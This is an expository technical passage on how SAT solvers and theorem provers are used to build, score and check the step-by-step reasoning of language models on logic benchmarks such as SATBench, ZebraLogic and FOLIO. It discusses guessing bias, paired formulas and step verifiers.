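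The solver check compares only the two verdicts, so it can miss a misworded condition that doesn't change the verdict. The yes-or-no label is then still correct for the problem as worded. But if a language model gives an assignment that satisfies the wording and violates the original clause, it would lose credit for a right answer.

Checking each clause separately avoids this. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, did so for formulas with two literals per clause. One version of their test uses fixed sentence patterns, so the wording can't drift. In the other, a language model writes a short spy, heist or detective passage for each clause. A validator based on a language model then identifies which two people the passage mentions and whether it affirms or denies the statement about each. If the result differs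 from the original clause, the model rewrites the passage, and after three failures a fixed pattern replaces it. In this version, 95.4% of the clauses passed at the first attempt and 3.3% ended up using a fixed pattern.

A story can also suggest facts that no clause contains. For example, readers may assume that a scientist can't run two experiments at once, although the formula allows it. SATBench's prompt therefore tells the language model that the story adds no rules and that all the decisions are independent.

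Wei and colleagues set the difficulty by the number of clauses, with 4 to 19 for easy puzzles, 20 to 30 for medium and 31 to 50 for hard. Even the hard formulas are far smaller than those in the SAT Competition, so the solver's label is the part of the puzzle least likely to be wrong.

### Grid puzzles with exactly one solution

In a grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, several houses stand in a row, each with one owner, one car, one pet and so on. Clues such as "the cat lives next to the horse" determine who has what. ZebraLogic, a widely used set, has 1,000 puzzles ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026, *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*).

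A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible grids, because each attribute's values can be arranged in N! ways, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The smallest puzzles have 4 possible grids and the largest about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

Each puzzle is designed so that its clues allow exactly one completed grid. A solver can confirm this by finding a solution, then searching again with an added clause that forbids it. If the second search returns "unsat", the solution is unique. Every entry in the grid then follows from the clues, so each cell supplies one entailment question.

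A unique solution also makes the answer key easy to rebuild, because any correct solver must arrive at the same grid. The public version of ZebraLogic doesn't include the solutions, and *SymStep* (2026) describes recomputing them with a separate solver.

A model is very unlikely to solve any but the smallest puzzles by guessing. Scorers can count whole puzzles or single cells, and the two scores can differ widely. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports results for grid puzzles with five irrelevant clues added. On 4 × 5 grids, OpenAI's o3-mini filled in 66% of the cells correctly but solved only 42% of the puzzles. On 2 × 3 grids, the weaker GPT-4o mini got 70% of the cells and 36% of the puzzles right. One wrong entry usually forces another, because two houses can't share a value.

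Wei and colleagues point out that grid puzzles always have a solution, so they never test whether a language model notices that a set of conditions is impossible.

### Problems built around a known proof

A generator can also set the answer before it writes the problem. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program that starts from a conclusion, such as "Alice is a mammal", and works backwards. It adds a rule that leads to the conclusion, then rules or facts that support the conditions of that rule, and continues until the proof reaches a chosen length. Each new step uses properties that appear nowhere else, so the conclusion has only one derivation.

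The program builds several such proofs, each with its own conclusion. It leaves one intact and breaks the others by removing a fact or rule, or by inserting or deleting a "not". The language model receives all the facts and rules in random order and must pick the one conclusion that follows. Random five-letter strings replace words such as "mammal", so knowledge about animals doesn't help.

The labels need no solver if the construction works as intended, but a programming error or an overlooked second derivation could make a "broken" conclusion follow from the premises. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 problems from each configuration and used Z3 to check that the intended conclusion is entailed and that none of the others is. Every sampled problem passed, so the true error rate in each configuration is probably below about 3 in 1,000.

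The same audit would expose contradictory premises. If a misplaced "not" made the facts inconsistent, Z3 would report that the broken conclusions also follow, and the problem would fail the audit.

### Why a bare verdict rewards guessing

The simplest way to score a SATBench answer is to compare its verdict, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", with the solver's label. When the two labels are equally common, a language model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer is right about half the time.

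Many language models come close to doing that. On SATBench's hard puzzles, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 89.3% of the satisfiable ones but only 13.2% of the unsatisfiable ones. It answered "satisfiable" almost equally often for both kinds, so its answers hardly depended on whether the puzzle was satisfiable. Across all the models that Wei and colleagues tested, average accuracy on hard puzzles was 67.3% for satisfiable ones and 39.3% for unsatisfiable ones.

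The bias towards answering "satisfiable" is common among language models but not universal. DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length, correctly answered 71.4% of the hard satisfiable puzzles and 83.6% of the hard unsatisfiable ones.

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score in 2025, at 89.4%. It got 65.0% of hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, which Wei and colleagues describe as close to the 50% that guessing would give. But it was also right on 91.1% of hard satisfiable puzzles, so it wrongly called at most 8.9% of them unsatisfiable. The model therefore did better than the comparison with guessing suggests, since a guesser would answer "unsatisfiable" equally often for both kinds of puzzle.

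Asking for more than a verdict makes guessing harder. If the answer is "satisfiable", the language model can be required to give an assignment, which a program can check. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, and found a large gap between right verdicts and right reasons:

| Language model | Satisfiable: right verdict | Satisfiable: valid reasoning too | Unsatisfiable: right verdict | Unsatisfiable: valid reasoning too |
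|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Part of the gap may come from errors by the judge, GPT-4o, which had to extract the assignment from the model's text and treat any variable missing from the text as false. Human reviewers found that 93% of its judgements were right, and that it made most of its errors by extracting only part of an assignment.

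Es-sebbani and colleagues found a wider gap on their formulas with two literals per clause. On one group of satisfiable formulas with 10 clauses, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the right verdict every time but a valid assignment only 1.7% of the time. Its verdict was wrong on every contradictory formula with five clauses, apparently because it answered "satisfiable" throughout. Of the seven models, Qwen3-Next held up best on the contradictory formulas, with its accuracy falling from 100% at five clauses to 76.7% at 100 clauses.

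These contradictory formulas are easy for an algorithm to check because each two-literal clause amounts to an "if" statement. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some chain of these statements leads from a variable to its negation and another leads back. A language model only has to follow the chains, but it must do so correctly even as they get longer.

When a language model answers "unsatisfiable," there is no assignment to check. Wei and colleagues had the solver identify an unsatisfiable core, and GPT-4o judged whether the language model's explanation agreed with it. A formula can contain several separate contradictions, so the judge needs some freedom to accept explanations that differ from the solver's core. A formal proof would remove the need for a judge, but the language model would have to write it in a format that a checker can read.

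In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave credit for "satisfiable" only if a solver confirmed the assignment, but required no proof for "unsatisfiable". Under this rule, a language model that doesn't know the answer does better to guess "unsatisfiable". The models they tested still favored "satisfiable". On unsatisfiable formulas, 80% of Llama3-70B's completed answers were "satisfiable". Its written reasoning consisted largely of proposing assignments and checking them, which can show that a formula is satisfiable but can't easily show that it is unsatisfiable.

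Sourav and Balwani then told Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases, work out what follows from each case, look for contradictions, and answer "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. Its accuracy on the unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. This shows that much of the failure came from its approach. It doesn't show how much the model's reasoning improved, because a model that just answered "unsatisfiable" more often would also score better on these formulas.

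### Pairs that differ by one edit

Random 3-SAT formulas make the problem with verdicts worse, because nearly all large ones are satisfiable below a density of about 4.27 clauses per variable and unsatisfiable above it. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) showed how this affects accuracy in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, which tested 12 language models on more than 2,700 formulas.

In the first experiment, every formula had 75 variables and the density ranged from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" at every density, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5 and fell towards zero at 5.0 and above. Testing only sparse formulas would have made these models appear to solve 3-SAT almost perfectly. The clear exceptions at high density were GPT-5 and o1, two OpenAI models that reason before they answer.

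In the second experiment, all the formulas were unsatisfiable but had low densities, from 3.5 to 4.0, so judging by density would give the wrong answer. There were 70 formulas at each size, and accuracy dropped sharply at 25 or more variables. Models trained to reason did better than the others but also got worse as the formulas grew.

For the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned each unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one with a single edit. They reversed one literal, replaced one literal with another variable, or deleted one clause. The small formula that served as an example of a certificate shows how this works:

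- Unsatisfiable: x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y, ¬x ∨ ¬y
- Satisfiable: x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y, ¬x ∨ y

The two formulas differ only in the last literal, and the second is true when x and y are both true. They have the same length, variables and density, so a language model can't infer the answer from any of these. The model earns credit only if it gets both formulas right. Zhang and colleagues call the share of pairs a model gets right the Accurate Differentiation Rate.

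| Behaviour | Right on satisfiable | Right on unsatisfiable | Accuracy | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 25% |
| Never misses a satisfiable formula, finds 60% of contradictions | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

From 25 variables upwards, the accuracy of every model except GPT-5 was around 50%, while the pair score was often below 20%. The low pair scores show that these models could hardly distinguish the two kinds of formula, despite answering about half the problems correctly. Scores below 20% are lower than coin-flipping would give, because a model that strongly prefers one answer rarely gives different answers to the two formulas in a pair.

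GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50. Only about a fifth of the runs at 50 variables finished before the time limit, so the 35% figure is weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

The pairs are also harder than ordinary random formulas for a reason unrelated to bias. Suppose that changing one clause of an unsatisfiable formula makes it satisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies the new formula must violate the old clause, because otherwise it would satisfy the old formula too. All three literals of the old clause are therefore false in every solution, which fixes the values of three variables. A plausible guess is much less likely to work than it is on an ordinary sparse formula, which usually has many solutions.

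With two literals per clause, GPT-5 still did well at up to 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10. A fast method exists for these formulas, so Claude Opus 4 probably had trouble following many implications accurately.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the 3-SAT pairs as questions about graphs. In the vertex cover problem, the task is to choose at most k points so that every line in the graph touches a chosen point. Each rewritten question has the same answer as the original formula, but GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables was 79% on the formulas and only about 27% on the graphs. The graph version is longer and lists connections instead of clauses, so it can read very differently from the formula.

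### Solver effort is a poor guide to what language models find hard

If a language model searched the way a SAT solver does, it should struggle with the formulas that need the longest search. Some test designers use a similar idea. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) introduces ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of grid puzzles that have about as many possible grids as the original ZebraLogic puzzles but produce far more conflicts when Z3 solves them.

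*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested the idea directly with Tseitin's odd-and-even formulas, each of which comes from a graph. Half of the graphs were ladders, with two rails joined by rungs. A refutation can work along a ladder rung by rung, handling only a few variables at a time. The others were random graphs with three lines at each corner, which are usually too well connected for a refutation to do this.

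Both kinds of formula have about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three literals per clause, and all of them are unsatisfiable. But the solver Glucose's average number of conflicts was 3.3 times as high on the random-graph formulas at about 12 variables, and 51 times as high at about 60. Verma repeated the test with five other solvers, and the larger random-graph formulas were harder for them too. All six solvers gave every formula the same label.

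Verma then gave 243 formulas to each of three language models and asked for a verdict on each one. The table lists how often each model was right.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-and-even, random graph (harder for solvers) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Odd-and-even, ladder (easier for solvers) | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable (easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose) | 27% | 0% | 2% |
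| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Solver effort did not consistently predict the models' errors. If it had, every model would have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 Maverick did worse by 32. The pooled difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. On random unsatisfiable formulas, which took the solver the least work, two of the models almost never gave the right answer. The two Llama models did best by far on the satisfiable formulas, which fits the bias towards answering "satisfiable". Mistral's low score there is mostly due to missing answers, since it gave no verdict on 58% of those prompts.

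The 51-fold difference makes this experiment look like a stronger test of the idea than it was. That figure is for formulas with about 60 variables, but Verma measured the language models' accuracy on formulas with 12 to 30, because the models fail on nearly all larger ones. At 12 to 24 variables, the solver's effort differed only about three- to fourfold. The models' accuracy might have differed more if they had been able to handle larger formulas.

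In a second experiment, Verma took the standard pigeonhole formula for each number of holes from 3 to 7 and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the order of clauses and literals. These changes don't affect the formula's meaning or the length of its shortest refutation. Llama 3.3 got all five standard formulas right but only 6.7% of the renamed and shuffled versions. Llama 4 Maverick got none of the standard formulas right and 6.7% of the renamed and shuffled versions.

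Llama 3.3 may have recognised a textbook formula from its training data. To test this, Verma wrote satisfiable formulas that resemble the pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of similar random formulas. This suggests recognition, but the difference was smaller than the threshold Verma had set in advance for drawing that conclusion. Whatever the cause, a correct answer on the standard formula was not evidence that the model could refute it.

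None of the three was among the strongest language models of 2026. A fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results. Stronger models might handle renaming, and their errors might correlate more closely with solver effort. Still, the result shows that a test author can't assume this correlation, and that a benchmark should include renamed and reordered copies of its formulas. The copies take almost no work to make, since the original label still applies.

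### Scores of newer language models

The 2025 SATBench scores are out of date. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tested newer models on 525 of the 2,100 puzzles and scored only the verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 56.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, reached 97.2% after Sun and Meel trained it to call solvers, using other SATBench puzzles.

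Before the training, Qwen3.5-9B had scored 14.1%, far below what guessing would give. Fewer than a fifth of its responses contained an answer in the required format, so its score measured how well it followed the format more than how well it reasoned.

Strong models now score above 90% on SATBench verdicts, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Tests that ask for a complete solution leave more room. Sun and Meel also used Enigmata, a collection of 1,901 puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, in which a program checks the solution. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.9%. These scores are about 20 points lower, but the puzzles differ in other ways too, so the form of the answer explains only part of the drop.

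Enigmata's "logic" group has 180 items, split equally among zebra puzzles, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and FOLIO questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.6% on the group and GPT-5.6 Luna 63.9%. Some of FOLIO's labels and formulas are faulty, so the combined scores are an uncertain guide to how well these models solve the other two kinds of puzzle.

Skaisgiris and colleagues tested small models on ZebraLogic with and without a solver. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, solved 52.7% of the puzzles when it answered directly. It solved 84.9% when it translated the clues for a solver and got feedback if the solver found no solution or more than one.

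| Number of possible grids | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| under 10³ | 98% | 97% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 71% | 97% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 7% | 83% |
| 10¹⁰ and above | 0% | 52% |

The solver searches the larger grids easily, so the remaining errors with a solver come mainly from the translation. The comparison puts direct answers at a disadvantage because the models had to finish within 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time). The version of Qwen3-4B trained to think at length scored only 27.5% without a solver, probably because it often ran out of tokens.

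Language models improved quickly on similar puzzles in 2026. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on Sudoku-type grids and mazes. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in any of the three sets. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of the hard puzzles in one set, a Sudoku variant called Snowflake, in under a minute each. The April Snowflake puzzles came from an earlier version of the generator, so the two rounds are not strictly comparable.

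On the Sudoku-Extreme set, the October models still failed often, and many of the failures were missing answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50 puzzles. Provider errors ended GPT-6 Astra's attempts on 6 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 11, after up to 52 minutes. Earlier, GPT-5 had a similar problem on the larger 3-SAT pairs. If a test counts missing answers as wrong, its scores reflect the time and token limits as well as the reasoning, especially on the hardest items.

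GPT-5's pair scores on random 3-SAT were measured before these gains. Newer models can solve Sudoku-type puzzles that models from a few months earlier could not, so GPT-5's 35% at 50 variables probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do.

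## Can a solver check each step of a model's reasoning?

A language model can reach a right verdict or fill in a grid correctly through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 written solutions from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Among the correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning ranged from 50% for Mistral-7B to 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The study scored each solution and counted anything below 0.8 as flawed, so these shares depend on the cut-off.

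A model may also be able to produce the right answer without working through the steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions to maths problems that end in the right answer even though the steps don't lead to it. When the researchers made the models answer without any working, the right answer was often among the top candidates, especially for problems with such solutions. The paper attributes much of this to memorised training data.

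### Testing one step at a time

A solver can test a written step in the same way as a conclusion. A program, usually another language model, translates the premises and each step into formulas, and the solver looks for a countermodel to each step. Suppose the premises are "all poodles are dogs", "all dogs are mammals" and "Bella is a poodle", and a language model writes three steps:

| Written step | Premises with the step's negation | Verdict |
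|---|---|---|
| Bella is a dog | unsat | follows |
| All mammals are dogs | sat, for example with a cat that is a mammal and not a dog | does not follow |
| So Bella is a mammal | unsat | follows |

The second query uses the step itself instead of its negation. For "all mammals are dogs", this query is also satisfiable because the premises contain nothing about other mammals, so the step is undetermined.

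Checkers often add each accepted step to the premises before testing the next one. Like a learned clause, an accepted step removes no models, so adding it can't change a later verdict, but it can shorten the solver's search. Rejected steps have to stay out. If the premises also included "Tom is a mammal", the model might next write "Tom is a dog". A checker that had kept the rejected step "all mammals are dogs" would accept this, even though it doesn't follow from the premises.

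If an evaluator leaves out the bad step, every later step that relies on it can also count as an error. To check whether a later step is a new mistake, the evaluator can put the rejected step back and test again. If "Tom is a dog" now follows, the model correctly inferred it from the rejected step. This test works only if the rejected step is consistent with the premises, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

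### A supported statement can have a bad reason

Suppose the model had explained its last step by saying, "All mammals are dogs and Bella is a dog, so Bella is a mammal." This reasoning is invalid, like concluding from a wet path that it rained. The solver would still accept "Bella is a mammal" because it follows from the premises, whatever reason the model gave.

To test the reason a model gives for a step, the solver must receive only the statements the model cited. For example, "All mammals are dogs" and "Bella is a dog" don't imply that Bella is a mammal, because they have a countermodel in which Bella is a dog but not a mammal. Even a reason that passes this test may not be the one that produced the answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 88% of the questions in one science test correctly without writing any steps, according to *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Such a model could write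 a valid argument for an answer it had reached in some other way, and no query about the formulas would reveal this.

### Equal answers, different reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* introduces MATP, a checker that tests each step of a model's reasoning against the premises. Ten language models each answered 1,083 true-or-false questions from FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProntoQA-OOD, whose problems use invented categories such as "gorpus". GPT-4o translated the premises, the conclusion and all the steps of an answer into logic together, so that the same word would get the same predicate. The theorem prover Vampire then labelled each step true if the premises entail it, false if they contradict it, and unknown otherwise.

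To separate translation errors from reasoning errors, MATP compares Vampire's verdict on the question's conclusion with the data set's label. If they disagree, or if the formulas don't run, GPT-4o translates again, up to three times in total. If the last attempt also fails, MATP sets the answer aside.

| Data set | Translations that ran | Of those, verdict matched the label | Answers set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
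| ProntoQA-OOD | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| ProofWriter | 99.5% | 99.2% | 1.2% |
| FOLIO | 96.1% | 70.9% | 31.9% |

MATP's results for FOLIO therefore cover only the two thirds of answers that were easiest to translate. Some of the others were probably translated correctly but had a wrong label in FOLIO.

A matching verdict on the conclusion doesn't show that every step was translated correctly. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated it as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't entail, so MATP marked a sound step as unsupported.

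To measure such errors, three of the researchers labelled the steps in 600 answers by hand. The table gives each method's agreement with their judgements as a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels and is 100 when agreement is perfect. As baselines, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged the steps without a prover.

| Data set | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94 | 48 | 61 |
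| ProofWriter | 91 | 49 | 42 |
| FOLIO | 84 | 45 | 38 |

The two models often marked a correct step as false or unknown when it relied on several premises, and they confused "false" with "unknown". The gap may look larger than it is, because macro F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. MATP scored 100 on ProntoQA-OOD for eight of the ten models and 55 for another, with only 20 answers sampled from each model.

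The ten models' final answers were about equally accurate on ProntoQA-OOD, which means little because every conclusion in that sample is true. Their reasoning differed much more. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's answers had only correct steps and, by MATP's test, a complete proof. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without a complete proof.

On a ProofWriter question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both answered correctly, but two of GPT-3.5's steps had no support in the premises and a third contradicted them. On another, GPT-3.5 was asked to judge "Fiona is not big" but instead proved that Anne is big, and still answered correctly. The paper notes that models often answer "false" when they are uncertain, which can make them right by luck. Conversely, GPT-4o derived "Bob is white" without a faulty step and then gave the wrong final answer.

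MATP's test for a complete proof is weaker than its test of single steps. It checks whether the correct steps alone, without the original premises, entail the conclusion. If one of those steps is the conclusion itself, the proof passes even when the earlier steps don't lead to it. A sound argument can also fail because the model didn't restate a rule it used. The number of proofs judged complete therefore depends partly on how much a model writes out, while the labels for single steps do not.

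### Testing the reason that the model gives

To test the stated reason, LogicTrack makes a language model write each step as a context, an explanation and a new conclusion. The context consists of premises and earlier verified conclusions, and the explanation supplies background such as "a father is a parent". GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the context and explanation entail the conclusion. The explanation about Bella would fail this test because the cited statements don't entail "Bella is a mammal".

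A step's score combines the solver's result with a grounding check, in which GPT-4o-mini judges whether the context comes from the premises and whether the added background is acceptable. If the score is too low, the model receives the reason and rewrites the step before continuing. After two failed attempts, the best version is kept, so a finished solution can still contain steps that scored too low.

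Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight data sets, including FOLIO, ProofWriter and SARA, which contains questions about tax law. The table gives averages for four of the models, with and without LogicTrack.

| Language model | Right answers | Right answers with every step verified | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% | 62.7% → 54.8% |
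| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% | 37.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% | 38.3% → 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% |

Without LogicTrack, Gemini gave the most correct answers of the four models but had fewer fully verified solutions than GPT-5-nano. Gemini may write in a way that is harder to formalise, since the unverified steps include those that GPT-4o-mini could not translate as well as those that the solver refuted or left undecided. The paper gives no separate figure for translation failures, so the comparison does not show that Gemini reasons worse. GPT-4o-mini tries again if a formula has a syntax error, but nothing catches a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

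The scoring also seems to group some steps that do not follow from the premises with steps the solver could not decide. A refuted step gets no credit from the solver, while an "undecided" step gets partial credit because the question may have been too hard for the solver. A step such as "all mammals are dogs", which has a clear countermodel but is not refuted, seems to count as undecided.

Most of the accuracy gain probably comes from giving the model feedback and another attempt, rather than from the solver. On SARA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2% with the full score, and to 71.0% with the grounding check alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the grounding check alone did slightly better than the full score. The solver mainly affected verification. With it, 11% of GPT-4o-mini's steps on SARA remained unverified, compared with 37% without it.

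Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 solutions, many of which showed a wrong step, a marker for going back, and the corrected step. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy without a solver rose from 55.1% to 68.1%, but the share of its steps that went unverified barely changed. Averaged equally over the eight data sets, it was 42% before this training and 43% after.

### Rewarding steps that add something

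A step can follow from the premises and still be useless. "Bella is a poodle" restates a premise, and "Bella is a dog or she is not" is true in every case. If training rewarded every valid step, a language model could earn the reward by repeating itself.

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, describe a training method called SPRING that rewards new deductions. The model writes the clues of a puzzle as formulas, then alternates between a sentence of reasoning and a formula for Z3 to check. Suppose that in a grid puzzle, Bob lives in the house where someone drinks tea, and the person in house 2 drinks tea. Z3 would classify possible steps as follows:

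| Step | Classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in house 2 | novel | it follows from the clues, and no earlier step implies it |
| Bob does not live in house 1 | valid, not novel | the previous step already implies it |
| Bob lives in only one house | tautological | the rules of all such puzzles imply it |
| Bob drinks coffee | contradictory | it conflicts with the clues |

The test for novelty uses the puzzle's general rules and the earlier steps, but leaves out the clues. If it included them, no valid step would count as novel, because every valid step follows from the clues. A step that only repeats one clue doesn't count as novel. But under this definition, a step that joins two clues with "and" would count, although it makes no progress.

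A right answer earns 0.60, the largest part of the reward. Novel steps can add as much as 0.40 and agreement between the steps and the final solution as much as 0.30, while contradictions can subtract as much as 0.15. These solver-based rewards count in full if the answer is right and at half weight if it is wrong. The model receives them only if its own formulas for the clues are consistent and lead to a single answer, which filters out many bad translations.

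Ali and colleagues trained four models on ZebraLogic puzzles, truth-teller puzzles and analytical questions from a law school admission test. The table shows the share of 700 ZebraLogic test puzzles that each model solved completely. The first column gives the score of the better of two versions trained without solver rewards.

| Language model | No solver rewards | Solver rewards without novelty | All solver rewards |
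|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

All four models improved here with the reward for novelty, but three of them did worse without it than with no solver rewards. With the novelty reward, the models also beat the versions without solver rewards on the other two kinds of problem, by 5 to 16 percentage points.

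The solver rewards also changed how Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote. With the novelty reward, its successful solutions shortened from an average of 35 steps to 22, and its unsuccessful ones from 49 to 9. Contradictions in the unsuccessful ones fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per 100 steps.

About 99% of this model's formal steps could be parsed, and 99% of the parsed steps were valid, even on puzzles it got wrong. It may have failed those puzzles because it stopped before deducing enough, which fits the fact that its unsuccessful solutions were short, or because it misread a clue. Z3 checks the steps against the model's own version of the clues, so if the model misread a clue, its steps can still be valid, but for a slightly different puzzle. This problem can arise whenever models are trained to write their own formulas.

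### Commonsense, suppositions and long solutions

A strict check rejects reasonable steps that rest on unstated facts. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the missing premise. In one example, the text gives Charlie's birth year as 2005, and the step to check is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The step doesn't follow until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

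Such premises are easy to get slightly wrong. This one does not contradict the claim "Charlie is at most 15", although the paper states that it would. It sets only an upper limit, so a Charlie aged 14 satisfies both, and the solver would find the claim undetermined. To refute the claim, the model would also need to state a lower limit, such as "age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one".

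Adding premises can also make a bad step pass the solver's check. For example, "all mammals are dogs" passes if the model proposes the same statement as commonsense. Only a second language model, which judges whether the premises are acceptable, can prevent this.

On ProofWriter, 45% of the answers passed every check, and 94% of those were right, compared with 76% of all answers. On biomedical questions, only 86 of 340 answers passed, and 84% of those were right, compared with 81% overall, a difference that could be due to chance. On ProofWriter, when the model revised solutions that had failed, the share that passed rose from 45% to 60%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 76% to 74%.

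Hedged sentences cause a different problem. Feng and colleagues report a tax-law answer that failed because the solver's language could not express "there might be jurisdictional implications". MATP deletes sentences with phrases such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before checking, but a solver could check some of them. For example, "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus" means that "Wren is a gorpus" doesn't follow from the premises, and a solver could confirm this by finding a countermodel.

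Suppositions need care as well. Suppose every character in a puzzle always lies or always tells the truth, and A, B and C make these statements:

- A: "B is a liar."
- B: "A and C are of the same type."
- C: "A tells the truth."

A good solution might start by supposing that A tells the truth, which makes B a liar. B's statement is then false, so C is a liar too, but C's statement is true, which is a contradiction. A must therefore be a liar and B truthful. The step "B is a liar" contradicts the premises if a solver tests it on its own, although it was correct under the supposition. The translation therefore has to include the supposition, as in "if A tells the truth, B is a liar". Mathematical proofs often use suppositions. *Safe* (2025), which checks mathematical solutions in the proof assistant Lean, lets its translator mark steps that need no check or that Lean cannot handle.

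These problems all get worse as solutions get longer. If a translator gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of translating a 100-step solution without error. Most of the solutions it mistranslates would be sound ones that now appear to contain a mistake. Solutions from models that reason at length also include false starts, and a checker that counts every rejected step penalises a model for exploring an idea and dropping it.

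## What does a verdict prove when the model writes the formulas itself?

When a checker mistranslates one of a model's steps, the checker's report is wrong but the model's answer stays the same. In many other systems, the language model translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas, and the solver's verdict becomes the answer. A mistranslation can then change the answer, and the result still looks like a proof.

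### The model translates and the solver decides

In 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM introduced a division of labour in which the language model only has to express the problem as formulas and the solver does the deduction. SatLM sent a single query to Z3, according to Sun and Meel. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes the resulting reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

That condition often failed. With LINC, GPT-4 answered 98.3% of ProofWriter questions correctly, 26 percentage points more than when it reasoned in words. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% when reasoning in words. Olausson and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance.

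Logic-LM did worse on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from the US law school admission test. With Logic-LM, GPT-4 got 19.6% of the questions right, about what guessing among five options would give, compared with 35.1% when it reasoned in words. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logic-LM obtained a usable result on only a third of the questions, and that 60% of those answers were right.

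Newer systems let the model call the solver several times. The model writes a program, reads the verdict or error message, and revises the program before it answers. This helps most with programs that don't run. Ni and colleagues let GPT-4o repair its AR-LSAT programs using the error messages:

| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that ran | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 40.0% |
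| 2 | 97.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 36.5% |

The drop after the third round may partly be chance, since the test has only 230 questions. But nearly all the programs ran after two rounds, and more than half of the answers were still wrong. Error messages can point out a missing parenthesis but not a misstated rule.

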